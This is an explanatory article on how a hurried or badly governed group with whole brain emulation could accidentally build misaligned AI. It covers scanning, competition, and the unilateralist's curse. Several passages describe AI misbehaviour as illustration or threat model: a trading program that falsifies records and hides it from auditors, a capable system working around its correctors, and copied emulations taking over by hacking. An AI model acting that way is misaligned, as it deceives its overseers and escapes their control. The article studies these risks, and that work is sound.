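# The risk that an untrustworthy group with whole brain emulation creates unfriendly AI

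## Brain emulation, misaligned AI and how far the technology has come

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology that would copy a particular human brain into software that thinks, remembers and acts much as that person does. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so most writing about the dangers is argument and expert judgement. One danger is that a careless, hurried or badly governed group gets the technology, or an unfinished form of it, and accidentally builds an advanced AI with harmful goals. The group might set emulated researchers to work on AI and progress faster than its own checks can keep up with, or it might learn enough from an incomplete brain model to build a powerful AI that it does not understand.

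A misaligned AI is a capable AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend and that harm people. Earlier writers called such a system "unfriendly". Suppose a bank trains a program to raise its trading desk's recorded profit, and the program learns to falsify the records and hide this from the auditors. The bank wanted profit, but its training rewarded recorded profit, so the program took up the wrong goal. Misalignment differs from misuse, where an AI does harm because its owner asked for harm. It also differs from an ordinary bug, because a capable system can work around the people who try to correct it.

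### From a brain to a program

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is still the standard technical account. Sandberg and Bostrom, researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, developed this roadmap from a 2007 workshop. The basic method is to scan a brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on a large enough computer.

Scanning starts with a dead brain. Technicians use chemicals to preserve the tissue's structure, then remove the brain and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope photographs every slice. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from one slice to the next, and people correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections (synapses) between them. The slicing destroys the brain, so the same person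 can't be scanned again this way.

The second step turns the map into a model that can run. Modellers give every neuron a set of equations for how incoming signals change its voltage and when it fires, and every synapse a strength. Electron microscope images show shapes and contacts but very little chemistry, so modellers have to estimate these numbers from the tissue's appearance, from molecular labels, or from recordings of living brains. In the last step, a computer updates the state of every cell many times a second, feeds in signals from a simulated body and surroundings, and passes the output back to simulated muscles. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating the body and surroundings would take only a tiny share of the computing.

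Emulation therefore draws on scanning, computational neuroscience (the mathematical modelling of nerve cells and circuits) and computing power. The older recipe left the recording of living brain activity in the background. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough recent survey, treats it as equal in importance to mapping the brain's structure, because without recordings there is little data to set the model's parameters or test the model against.

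In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that an emulator needs a full list of the parts and the rules by which they interact, but does not need to know why the whole produces intelligence. Similarly, a programmer can write software that runs an old console's games without understanding the games. They add that some understanding is unavoidable in practice, since researchers have to know which data matter and what correct behaviour would look like. This matters for the risk because, if they are right, a group could own a working mind and understand little about how it works.

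Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outward behaviour, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behaviour at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which could copy the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, the model would most likely invent an answer, while an emulation of the writer would either have the memory or report that it had none.

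### How much detail, and how much computing

An accurate model of a computer can ignore the electric currents in its chips and track only the bits, because the logic does not depend on the exact behaviour of the currents. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. They assume that brains also have a level, somewhere between the atom and the whole brain, below which a modeller can replace the details with a summary. If brains have no such level, they write, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

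They distinguish eleven candidate levels, adapted from a scheme John Fiala proposed at the workshop. The table gives their estimates for one human brain running at normal speed. FLOPS are arithmetic operations per second, the usual measure of computing speed. The years are when a million dollars would first buy that speed. The earlier year is extrapolated from supercomputer prices and the later one from ordinary computer prices.

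| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Speed (FLOPS) | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |
| 2. Brain regions | Regions and the links between them | 0.00003 | No estimate | No estimate |
| 3. Neuron populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008 or 2023 |
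| 4. Spiking network | The firing of single neurons and the state of synapses | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 or 2042 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages within each cell | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 or 2068 |
| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 1 million | 10²⁵ | 2044 or 2087 |
| 7. Proteome | Also proteins and gene expression | 10 million | 10²⁶ | 2048 or 2093 |
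| 8. Protein complexes | Also the states of assembled proteins | 100 million | 10²⁷ | 2052 or 2100 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Also their places inside the cell | 1 billion | 10³⁰ | 2063 or 2119 |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and motion of every molecule | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111 or 2201 |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |

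In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants chose levels 4 to 6. Two hoped for something coarser, and two thought the first emulations might need parts of levels 8 and 9. Level 6 requires ten million times as much computing power as level 4, so there is no good estimate of how big a computer emulation needs until neuroscientists establish how much detail matters. The figures are also deliberately rough. The roadmap's inputs for level 4 (10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations each, a thousand steps a second) multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the printed figure. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a factor of ten moves their dates by only about five years. A project with a billion dollars instead of a million would have enough computing power 11 years sooner on the supercomputer trend and 19 years sooner on the slower one.

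Newer figures suggest that processing power is no longer the main obstacle, at least for simple neuron models. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one mouse neuron takes between 0.3 million and 4 million operations a second. If human neurons take the same, simulating 86 billion of them requires between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS, which is below the level 4 estimate. Memory and the speed at which chips exchange data are tighter limits. One modern graphics processor (GPU) can do the arithmetic for a whole mouse brain but holds only a fraction of the one to two terabytes that the model occupies.

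Lu and colleagues have run a network of 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 GPUs, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They took the wiring from brain scans whose smallest unit is a cube three millimetres wide, and filled in the rest statistically. The network is therefore not a copy of any particular person's brain, although it is the size of a human brain.

Sandberg and Bostrom also rank what would count as success. Their scale rises from a model with the ordinary rhythms of a sleeping or waking brain, to one that behaves like a generic member of the species, to one recognisable as a particular individual. Above these are an emulation that can do a human job, one that is conscious, and one that is the same person as the original. An emulation that can do the work of a skilled engineer can contribute to an AI accident whether or not it reaches the last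 two levels.

### Emulation and its neighbours

Much confusion about the subject comes from running together four kinds of system.

A full brain emulation reproduces one person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would, over long periods and while still learning. For example, an emulation made from a scan of a chip designer's brain could name her colleagues and continue her half-finished designs.

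A partial emulation reproduces some of what makes a brain capable without reproducing the person. In 2020 researchers at the Allen Institute, a neuroscience centre in Seattle, published a model of a small column of mouse visual cortex, with about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by a ring of 179,000 simpler ones. The model includes no other part of the mouse. The researchers can show it films converted into artificial nerve signals and compare its responses to moving stripes with those of real mice. A complete brain model that could not form lasting memories would also be a partial emulation, though a far more useful one.

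Brain-like AI borrows working principles from the brain without copying any particular individual. The older literature calls it neuromorphic AI. In 1951, Marvin Minsky and Dean Edmonds built an early and very modest example out of vacuum tubes and motorised dials, a small network of artificial neurons that learned from reward. In its profile *Whole brain emulation*, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours argues that the data gathered for emulation could easily teach people enough neuroscience to build AI inspired by the brain.

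AI built from scratch, which the older literature calls "de novo" AI, covers systems that engineers design or train without copying a brain, such as today's large language models. The border with brain-like AI is blurred because artificial neural networks began as crude models of real neurons, but the resemblance has weakened. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short summary of the larger report, calls modern AI architectures fundamentally different from brains and compares the likeness to that between cut glass and diamond.

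An emulation would probably start out with the motives of the person scanned, according to 80,000 Hours, but people can be selfish and cruel, and nobody knows whether those motives would last in so strange an environment. A brain-like AI isn't a copy of a particular person, so any goals it has come from its design and training, as with AI built from scratch.

### What being software allows

An emulated person would differ from the original in ways that have nothing to do with intelligence. Four of them recur throughout the debate.

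Raising and training a second chip designer takes twenty-five years or more, but copying an emulated one takes only as long as moving a file. At level 4 that file is about 8,000 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit network link could carry in roughly a week. The copies would begin with identical skills, memories and loyalties, then diverge as their experiences differed.

If a computer runs an emulation at 100 times human speed, the emulation gets 100 years of experience, called subjective time, in one calendar year. The same hardware could instead run roughly 100 copies at human speed. Running the copies is probably easier because each can have its own machine, whereas the parts of one fast brain must constantly exchange data, and the links between chips are already a bottleneck.

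How many copies can run, and how fast, depends on how much computing power exists when emulation first works. If scanning or neuroscience is the last obstacle, computers may by then be far more powerful than a single emulation requires. Researchers call this a hardware surplus (or overhang), and it would allow the first successful emulation to be copied into a large workforce almost at once.

**Saving and restoring.** The complete state of an emulation is a set of numbers that an operator can store. Sandberg and Bostrom mention back-up copies as a kind of insurance against death. An operator could also save a rested, well-briefed worker on Monday morning, run it until it tires, and then restore the Monday copy. Saved copies would also allow experiments that are impossible on a human being, such as asking the same person a question twice from the same saved state, with one detail changed.

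**Editing.** An operator can change any number in the model but may not know which one to change, because building an emulation might require little understanding of how the brain works. Crude edits would therefore come long before fine ones. Neuroscientists already make crude edits to models of the fruit fly's brain. They switch off chosen neurons in the software, see what stops working, and compare the result with real flies in which they have silenced the same cells. Nobody knows how to remove a craving or a moral scruple from a human emulation while leaving everything else intact.

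### What scientists have mapped

All of this assumes whole brain emulation, and the brain maps and recordings needed for it are still scarce. The table, drawn from Zanichelli and colleagues, shows how far mapping and recording had come by late 2025 in the five species they cover.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring map at synapse level | Largest recordings of single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten reconstructions | About half of all neurons at once |
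| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | Up to 80% of the brain, about once a second |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete, for a female brain and a male central nervous system | Roughly the top third of the brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million cortical neurons, twice a second |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | About 100 neurons from one probe |

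The worm's 1986 connectome was the first and took fifteen years to make. Researchers pieced it together from several animals and spent much of that time tracing cells by hand with coloured pens. Automation has since made mapping much faster. In 2018, tracing a fruit fly neuron took an average of 11 hours of human work. The FlyWire project, which mapped a whole female fly brain with some 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses, reduced this to 19 minutes of proofreading per neuron.

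The landmark project for mammals is MICrONS, a consortium that the US intelligence research agency IARPA set up in 2016. Its scientists recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a living mouse, then imaged a cubic millimetre of its cortex with an electron microscope. The block contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Modellers want function and structure from the same animal, and very few datasets provide both. But software identified the synapses, and by January 2025 people had checked only about 1,700 of the axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. The human sample, a sliver of tissue that surgeons removed while treating epilepsy, has been checked less thoroughly. It contains about 16,000 cells, and the first release included proofread versions of 104 of them.

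Going from a cubic millimetre to a whole mammalian brain mostly takes money and machines. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Having people proofread it would cost another $7 to $21 billion. The proofreading estimate may already be out of date, because Zanichelli and colleagues describe new tracing software that makes so few errors that proofreading a cubic-millimetre block costs about as much as imaging it.

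Recent zebrafish projects cost around $100 per neuron. The summary projects that costs will approach $1 by 2030, and it uses budgets of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. That is about $14 per neuron for the mouse and just over $1 for the human, so the human budget is enough only if the price falls as far as projected, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a fish. The data would take up about one exabyte (a million terabytes) for a mouse and more than 2,000 exabytes for a human at the finest resolution. At current speeds, imaging a human brain within ten years would take some 30,000 electron microscopes.

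### What the models can do

The fruit fly has the most impressive whole-brain model so far. Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 survey, published it with colleagues in 2024. They took over 127,000 neurons from the FlyWire map, gave them all the same simple firing rule, and guessed from each cell's likely neurotransmitter whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours. The only number they tuned was the overall strength of a synapse, which they set so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors would drive a neuron controlling a particular feeding muscle to about 80% of its maximum. The model agreed with 91% of 164 experimental results, mainly on feeding and grooming.

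That is strong evidence that wiring alone carries a lot of information, but much weaker evidence that a fly has been emulated. The model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, whereas a living brain is always active. The model also leaves out gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells) and nearly all chemical modulation, and Shiu's team tested it mostly on two circuits that biologists already knew well.

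The worm's connectome has been available for almost forty years, and volunteers in the OpenWorm project have been trying to build a digital worm since 2011. Yet the best recent model, BAAIWorm, covers only 136 of the 300 neurons and reproduces one behaviour, a zigzag crawl towards food. Part of the difficulty is that the wiring diagram is an unreliable guide to how signals travel. Randi and colleagues activated worm neurons one at a time and watched the others, across more than 23,000 pairs. Signals often took routes that the anatomy did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance.

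Researchers can also put a model into a virtual body, but realistic movement alone does not show that they have emulated an animal's brain. One recent virtual fly walks, flies and steers through winding trenches very realistically, but an artificial neural network trained on recordings of real flies controls it, using none of the fly's own wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which a minimal emulation needs an accurate and complete connectome, a realistic variety of cell types, neurons modelled in several compartments, interacting systems of chemical modulation, and connections that grow and disappear with experience. They scored published models on ten such dimensions and found none that did well on all of them. Some of the features do not appear in any model.

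The field has disappointed before. The Blue Brain Project began in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain, and the European Union's Human Brain Project took up related goals in 2013 with roughly €1 billion over ten years. According to an essay on the State of Brain Emulation Report's website, the effort produced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals proved harder than expected. Blue Brain had to guess most of its wiring from the shapes of neurons and how closely they passed each other, whereas today's fly models start from maps of actual wiring.

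### What is missing for a human brain

The largest gap is learning. A scan can show how strong a synapse probably was at the moment of death, since Holler and colleagues found in mouse cortex that bigger synapses are reliably stronger. But it can't show the rule by which that strength would have changed had the animal lived. Such changes unfold over hours and days through chains of molecular events that are hard to watch in living tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues know of no substantial dataset on them for the zebrafish larva, one of the easiest animals to observe. In every species they looked at, the longest recordings cover at most a hundredth of a lifetime.

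Other slow processes are nearly as poorly understood. Hundreds of small signalling proteins, called neuropeptides, diffuse through brain tissue and change how neurons respond for minutes or hours. Sensors exist for only a few of them, and no worm model includes them, although the worm has over 300. Hormones also matter, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, may too. Nobody yet knows which of these an emulation could leave out.

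In small animals, researchers can hope to learn how each neuron behaves by recording all of them. According to the survey, recording every neuron in a human brain will probably never be possible, because light does not penetrate deep into tissue and probes sample only small volumes. Researchers building a human emulation would therefore have to infer how each neuron behaves from how it looks. They plan to learn how the two are related in flies and fish, where they can measure both, and then apply this to mammals, but no one has shown that the same relationship holds there.

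These gaps make full emulation harder than a count of neurons suggests, but an incomplete emulation could still do useful work. A model of a human brain that could reason for an afternoon but not remember it the next day would not pass as the person it was modelled on. Its owner could still restore it from a saved copy each morning and put it back to work.

### When it might arrive

Few experts give dates, and those who do are extrapolating. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in 2008 that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if level 5 is detailed enough, with small mammals one to two decades sooner. Their forecast was mainly about computers. They also judged that the computers of 2008 were already powerful enough to emulate a honey bee, but no emulated bee had appeared by 2025, which suggests that data and neuroscience were holding the field back. In 2013 Eth and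 colleagues thought emulation would most likely be achieved by 2063. 80,000 Hours expects it this century, unless other forms of AI come first and change the course of events. In an article on the 2025 survey, *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, the Allen Institute gives "likely a few decades".

The nearest-term forecast, from the *at a glance* summary, is that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as insects and small fish, could arrive within the decade and cost a few hundred million dollars at most. Its authors estimate that a human project would cost $10 billion or more, and they do not expect a coalition of governments and companies to be ready to start one for about another ten years. They have an interest in the field's growth, and enthusiasts tend to predict dates that are too early.

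Brain emulation could also arrive earlier than forecast. AI already does most of the tracing of neurons, and it is improving quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so a single rich backer could speed up the field within a few years.

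## What makes a group untrustworthy with emulation technology

If one rich backer could speed up brain emulation within a few years, much would depend on how that backer and the people it pays behave. An untrustworthy group is one that others cannot rely on to use emulation safely. This definition can fit honest and kind people as well as criminals.

### Motives, competence and pressure

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a trustworthy person must be both willing and competent to do what others trust them to do. Most people would trust a sister with their house keys but not to perform surgery on them, because she lacks the skill. D'Cruz (2020), in *The Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy*, says distrust can be based on doubts about someone's will, integrity or competence. Integrity matters a good deal in organisations. For example, a laboratory can sincerely promise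 to test every emulation for a year, then drop the promise when a rival announces a launch date.

A group with emulation technology may be untrustworthy for three reasons. It may want to hurt people, or not mind hurting them. It may lack the competence to foresee or control what it builds. Or it may be well-meaning and competent, but under so much pressure from rivals, investors or its own superiors that it skips precautions.

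Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, divide the risks from AI in general in much the same way. They argue that people who look only for misuse and accidents overlook competition, which can push even careful people into taking risks. They cite the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched off emergency braking. The engineers worried that a car that braked too readily would look bad beside competitors' cars, and wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

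According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, one way to recognise pressure is to imagine different people in the same jobs. If the problem is a malicious owner, removing the owner removes most of the danger, and if it is a careless engineer, training may help. If the problem is pressure, the risk barely changes because the replacements face the same deadline and rivals.

A group can cause a disaster by accident without any ill will. An accident requires the group either to be wrong about what it has built or to suspect a problem and go ahead without checking. Incompetence is enough to explain the mistake, and pressure is enough to explain the missing check. Bad motives can still make an accident more likely, since people who don't care about bystanders do less to protect them.

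Calling a misaligned AI an accident doesn't excuse the group that built it. In the comments on the online post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah points out that people describe the Boeing 737 MAX incidents as accidents and still blame Boeing. Another commenter places negligent disasters, which nobody intends but somebody should have prevented, between accident and misuse. A group that used emulated researchers to build a misaligned AI could hardly claim it hadn't been warned, so most such cases are probably best described as negligence.

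### The group, the person scanned and the emulation

Distrusting a group is different from distrusting the person it scanned or the resulting software, though the three are easily confused. For example, a reckless company might emulate the brain of a scrupulous chip designer. Her emulation might refuse dangerous work, but the company could restore an earlier copy and rephrase the request.

A careful company may also have misjudged the person it scanned. Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, summarises a Carboncopies Foundation workshop where the foundation's founder, Randal Koene, raised an extreme version of this worry, asking whether a single bad actor, once emulated, might use the advantages of being software to dominate everyone else.

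Screening emulations for loyalty would help. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests that operators could put copies of an emulation through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and observe the software directly. The findings would apply only to the saved state that the operators tested, because copies change with experience. Shulman therefore proposes deleting each copy after a limited time and replacing it with a fresh one, which works only if the person scanned would consent.

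Even an honest company that scans an honest person could get an untrustworthy emulation, if the copy is inaccurate. In *Faithful simulation*, Yudkowsky (2016) asks how accurately a computer must simulate a brain for the simulation not to be "crazy or psychotic". He considers a simulation adequate for a purpose if using it has nearly the same expected value as using the original. An emulation could therefore be adequate for checking circuit diagrams but quite inadequate for deciding whether an experiment is too dangerous to run, and a company that had tested it only on circuit diagrams wouldn't know about the problem.

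### Useful emulations may come before trustworthy ones

This becomes a problem if inaccurate copies are good enough to sell before accurate ones exist. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, argues that incremental progress may yield productive but unstable or inhuman emulations before faithful ones. He imagines early emulations that loosely resemble amnesiacs with brain damage, and whose makers have gradually altered them, often in novel ways, to improve their work.

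A business or state that owned such emulations could use them right away, or it could wait until it had copies of people picked for their stability, loyalty and ethics and risk losing an enormous advantage to a competitor that didn't wait. The longer the wait, the more likely it is that somebody puts untrustworthy emulations to wide use. As a remedy, Shulman proposes that human supervisors monitor untrusted emulations while using them to speed up research into trustworthy ones.

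As he fears, an emulation that can reason for an afternoon could plausibly come before one that remains the same person for years, since it requires much less neuroscience. But nobody knows how far the features that make a brain productive can be separated from those that make it sane and decent. If the two are closely tied, an emulation unstable enough to be dangerous would also be too unstable to do much work.

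Even faithful emulations might not solve the problem. Wiley reports that at the 2019 workshop, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn wondered whether sacrificing part of an emulation's humanity might bring some other advantage. If it did, an owner could deliberately make a faithful copy less faithful.

### Four groups

A government that has a working emulation may be untrustworthy if it believes a rival is about to get one, even if it has the best scientists available and sincerely wants to protect its citizens. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon points out that an arms race can reward those who give up safety for speed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe found the same reasoning in the American debate about autonomous weapons, where the policymaker Bob Work said that the United States would pursue them only if its adversaries did and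 the speed of their machines put it at a disadvantage.

A government can also race against a rival that is making little effort to compete. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off the British bomb project. He later believed he had overestimated the German threat. Two governments with secret emulation projects could easily make the same mistake about each other.

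A laboratory with good intentions and patient funders can still fail because it lacks competence. D'Cruz observes that we may distrust someone's competence in only one field. A team could be excellent at slicing and tracing brain tissue but not know how to supervise a thousand fast copies of a programmer, or how to tell whether the AI those copies are writing is safe. If a team can copy a brain without knowing why it produces intelligence, as the 2008 roadmap says, then success at emulation is weak evidence that the team understands what it has made.

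Money and talent don't guarantee such understanding. A rich laboratory can hire the best neuroscientists, but none of them will have supervised an emulated workforce.

Shulman's 2010 paper suggests that competing firms renting out emulated workers might keep copying them until the pay for emulated work falls to the cost of the computers. After that, even a modest gain in productivity would let one line of emulations displace the rest. Shulman expects most experimental changes to an emulation to leave it impaired or mentally ill, but a few to make it more productive. If a change raises output but also raises the risk of insanity or altered values, competition could force every firm to adopt it. Salamon likewise warns that edited brains can quickly become inhuman.

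The managers might see all this and regret it, but if they turned the change down, their customers would go to a competitor that hadn't. Shulman's argument is strongest in a perfectly competitive market, and a firm with a long lead or well-protected patents would have more room to be careful. But it would still have to worry about what its customers did with the programmers it rented out. If it rented five hundred to a reckless AI company, it would give that company the workforce to create unfriendly AI by accident.

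**Thieves with a copied scan.** Thieves have bad motives, but they could still create unfriendly AI by accident. They might want to make money by having an engineer's stolen emulation write AI software for sale, and a misaligned AI would endanger them too. They are dangerous mainly because they did not build the emulation they are using. They may lack the original team's test records and know-how, they can't easily ask for help when the emulation behaves oddly, and fear of discovery gives them a reason to hurry. The scanned person's honesty offers little protection if the thieves can edit her copy or restart it whenever it refuses.

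### When any one group can act

When several groups have the technology, the most optimistic one can decide for everybody. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when each of several parties can take a step that affects them all, such as setting thousands of emulated researchers to work on AI, and each judges separately whether the step would do more good than harm. If it would in fact do harm, most groups see this and hold back, but the group that most underestimates the danger goes ahead and exposes the others to it.

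Their clearest historical example is Australia's rabbits. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two from England for hunting. He reportedly expected that a few could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The arithmetic is short. Let p be the chance that any one group wrongly judges a harmful step to be worth taking, and N the number of groups able to take it. Each group judges correctly with probability 1 − p, so all N do so with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

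1 − (1 − p)^N

If each group independently has a 5% chance of creating unfriendly AI, the chance that at least one does so is 5% with one group, 23% with five and 64% with twenty, even if no group becomes more careless.

Bostrom and colleagues derive p from a simple model in which each group's estimate of the step's value is the true value plus a random error. When the true value is negative, p is the chance of an error large enough to make the estimate positive. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one group wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time, and at least one of four does so about half the time. Groups in the model are as likely to overestimate the value as to underestimate it, and all of them want only the common good.

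The formula assumes that the groups' errors are independent, which is doubtful in a field with fewer than 500 specialists who read the same papers. If all twenty groups always made the same mistakes, the chance of at least one wrong decision would stay at 5%, so partly shared errors would put it somewhere between 5% and 64%. However, a blind spot common to the whole field would also raise p for every group. The formula also assumes that every group has the same p. Nineteen careful groups at 1% each have a 17% chance of at least one wrong decision, and adding a single reckless group at 50% raises that to 59%.

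A group that knows about the curse can allow for it by demanding a more favourable estimate before it acts. In the version of the model where the true value is as likely to be positive as negative, and errors again have a standard deviation of 1, the best rule for two groups is to act only on an estimate above 0.54, and for four groups only on one above 1. Groups might also learn from one another. The basic model rules this out by definition, as noted in the discussion of *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, but a group that sees nineteen capable rivals hold back has some evidence that it is being too optimistic. With emulation, that evidence would often be poor, because a rival that holds back may think the step too dangerous or may not have got the technology to work.

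One objection to deference is that much progress came from people who acted against the views of their contemporaries. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it's unclear whether more deference would have done good in the past. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his peers with the same access presumably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so much that a bias towards it was useful. Neither point settles the matter. But humanity survived every mistake in the historical record, so the record is a poor guide to steps that could end in an uncontrollable AI.

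### Whether any group would qualify, and who would judge

Perhaps no group should be trusted with this much power. No developer has a record of running human emulations safely, and even the most careful could fail in a way no one had imagined. On this view, calling some groups untrustworthy wrongly implies that the others can be trusted.

The objection is right about unlimited trust, but people usually trust someone to do a particular thing. A flying school lets a student fly alone around the airfield long before an airline lets her carry passengers. Similarly, a laboratory might be fit to run one emulation on an isolated computer for a week but unfit to run ten thousand emulations doing AI research.

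Differences between imperfect groups matter too. With twenty groups, cutting each group's chance of error from 5% to 1% lowers the chance that at least one takes a wrong step from 64% to 18%. With a hundred groups at 1%, that chance rises back to 63%, so if no group can reduce its own chance of error to zero, the number of groups able to act also matters. Keeping that number small is also risky because, as Salamon notes, a single clan of copied emulations could take over economically or by hacking.

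Someone would also have to decide which groups are fit to have the technology. The groups are poor judges of this, because those that fall prey to the unilateralist's curse are sincerely confident. A government can judge the firms on its territory, but it isn't impartial if it is in the race too. Bostrom and colleagues add that if each nation follows only its own laws, the curse recurs among nations, and the most optimistic nation is the most likely to permit the step.

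At the 2019 workshop, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether a small group of wise people or the public should control AI. He preferred the public, arguing that the few in charge today are just the corporate and military leaders who happened to take control. Wiley doubts that the average voter knows enough, and fears what a majority might do to minorities.

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, a majority vote among the groups able to act does well because the middle estimate decides instead of the most optimistic one. If every group had a veto, the most pessimistic would decide, which would overcorrect. Bostrom and colleagues do not settle who should have a vote. If only capable groups vote, the people an accident would harm have no say. Neither do laboratories that could have built emulations but held off because they thought them too dangerous, which tilts the vote towards optimists.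 If one of five nations wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result, the other four have good reason to exclude it, even though it is the one they most need to restrain.

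## How a group with working emulations could build a misaligned AI by accident

If nobody restrains the most reckless group, it could create a misaligned AI in at least three ways, even if its emulations are faithful copies and it has no wish to harm anyone. Its emulated researchers could design one before anyone knows how to make it safe. The group could edit its emulations to make them more capable or more obedient, and the edits could remove the values it was counting on. Or it could keep copying the hardest-working and most loyal emulations until those that remained no longer cared about human interests.

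### The claim that emulation is unstable

Salamon argued in a talk on emulation as a platform for safe AI that whole brain emulation "is not a stable state". She and Shulman prepared the talk for AGI-11, a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human mental abilities). Both worked at the time for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

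A state is stable, in her sense, if the world would stay in it. Human extinction qualifies, and she also counts totalitarianism and an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI that can do research improves its own design and soon far surpasses human abilities, whether or not people keep control of it. The present world is unstable, and she thinks a world with emulations would be too.

Her main argument is that if human researchers can design an AI as able as themselves, emulations of those researchers can design it faster, so a world with emulations will develop advanced AI unless something permanently stops the research. She adds that owners could alter emulated brains and keep the improvements, that a clan of copies could take over and then invent a powerful AI, and that competition could erode human values.

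The argument holds only if people could eventually solve the problem, because emulation can speed up slow work but can't help with a problem that people could never solve. A project that would take a team 500 years, and that nobody would therefore fund, would take the same team five years at 100 times human speed, as long as thinking is the bottleneck.

Instability is also not necessarily dangerous. Salamon herself thinks emulation probably improves humanity's chances overall. For an accident to happen, the group must either have some reason to build another AI or drift into building one, and then fail to align it.

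### Why build another AI at all

A group that dominates emulation already has thousands of skilled workers who never age and have roughly human values, which is most of what people want from an advanced AI. A new kind of AI would add little to this and could destroy it. On this view the group has no strong reason to hurry, and it might well decide to work out how to make an AI safe before building one. Its fast emulated staff could spend a subjective century on that problem in a single calendar year.

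But people do stupid things without a strong reason. The group may never hold the century-long debate, or may hold it after the work has begun. If so, it would help to develop the theory of AI safety well before emulation arrives, so that a manager who proposes waiting has respectable arguments and doesn't sound eccentric.

But some groups would also have sensible-looking reasons to go ahead with building a purpose-built AI. Emulations are expensive to run because the computer has to simulate parts of the brain that the job doesn't need. For an emulated chip designer, these include the parts that move her legs, recognise her relatives and make her hungry. If a purpose-built AI could do her job with a tenth of the computing, the same machines could do ten times the work. In the market that Shulman describes, where emulated workers earn barely enough to rent their computers, a firm that didn't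 make this saving would soon lose its customers.

Emulations can also refuse orders, get bored, quarrel and perhaps claim legal rights, so their managers might much prefer software with no opinions.

Rivals further weaken the case for waiting. Once several groups own fast emulations, each group has more time to think, but its rivals also have more time to work, so no group can count on a century undisturbed by rivals. A group can wait only if it is far ahead and knows that it is.

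A group with emulations might build another AI without ever deciding to. Salamon points out that computers would seem slow to a fast emulation. At 100 times human speed, a test that runs overnight takes more than a month of an emulated engineer's subjective time. She would have good reason to write a program that does more of the work without her, and her colleagues would have good reason to improve it. After some subjective years, or perhaps a few weeks by the calendar, the program might do most of the engineering.

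The lack of a strong motive would probably restrain a patient group with a long lead. It would be much less of a restraint on a group short of patience, competence or time, which is the kind most likely to have an accident.

### Research that outruns its supervisors

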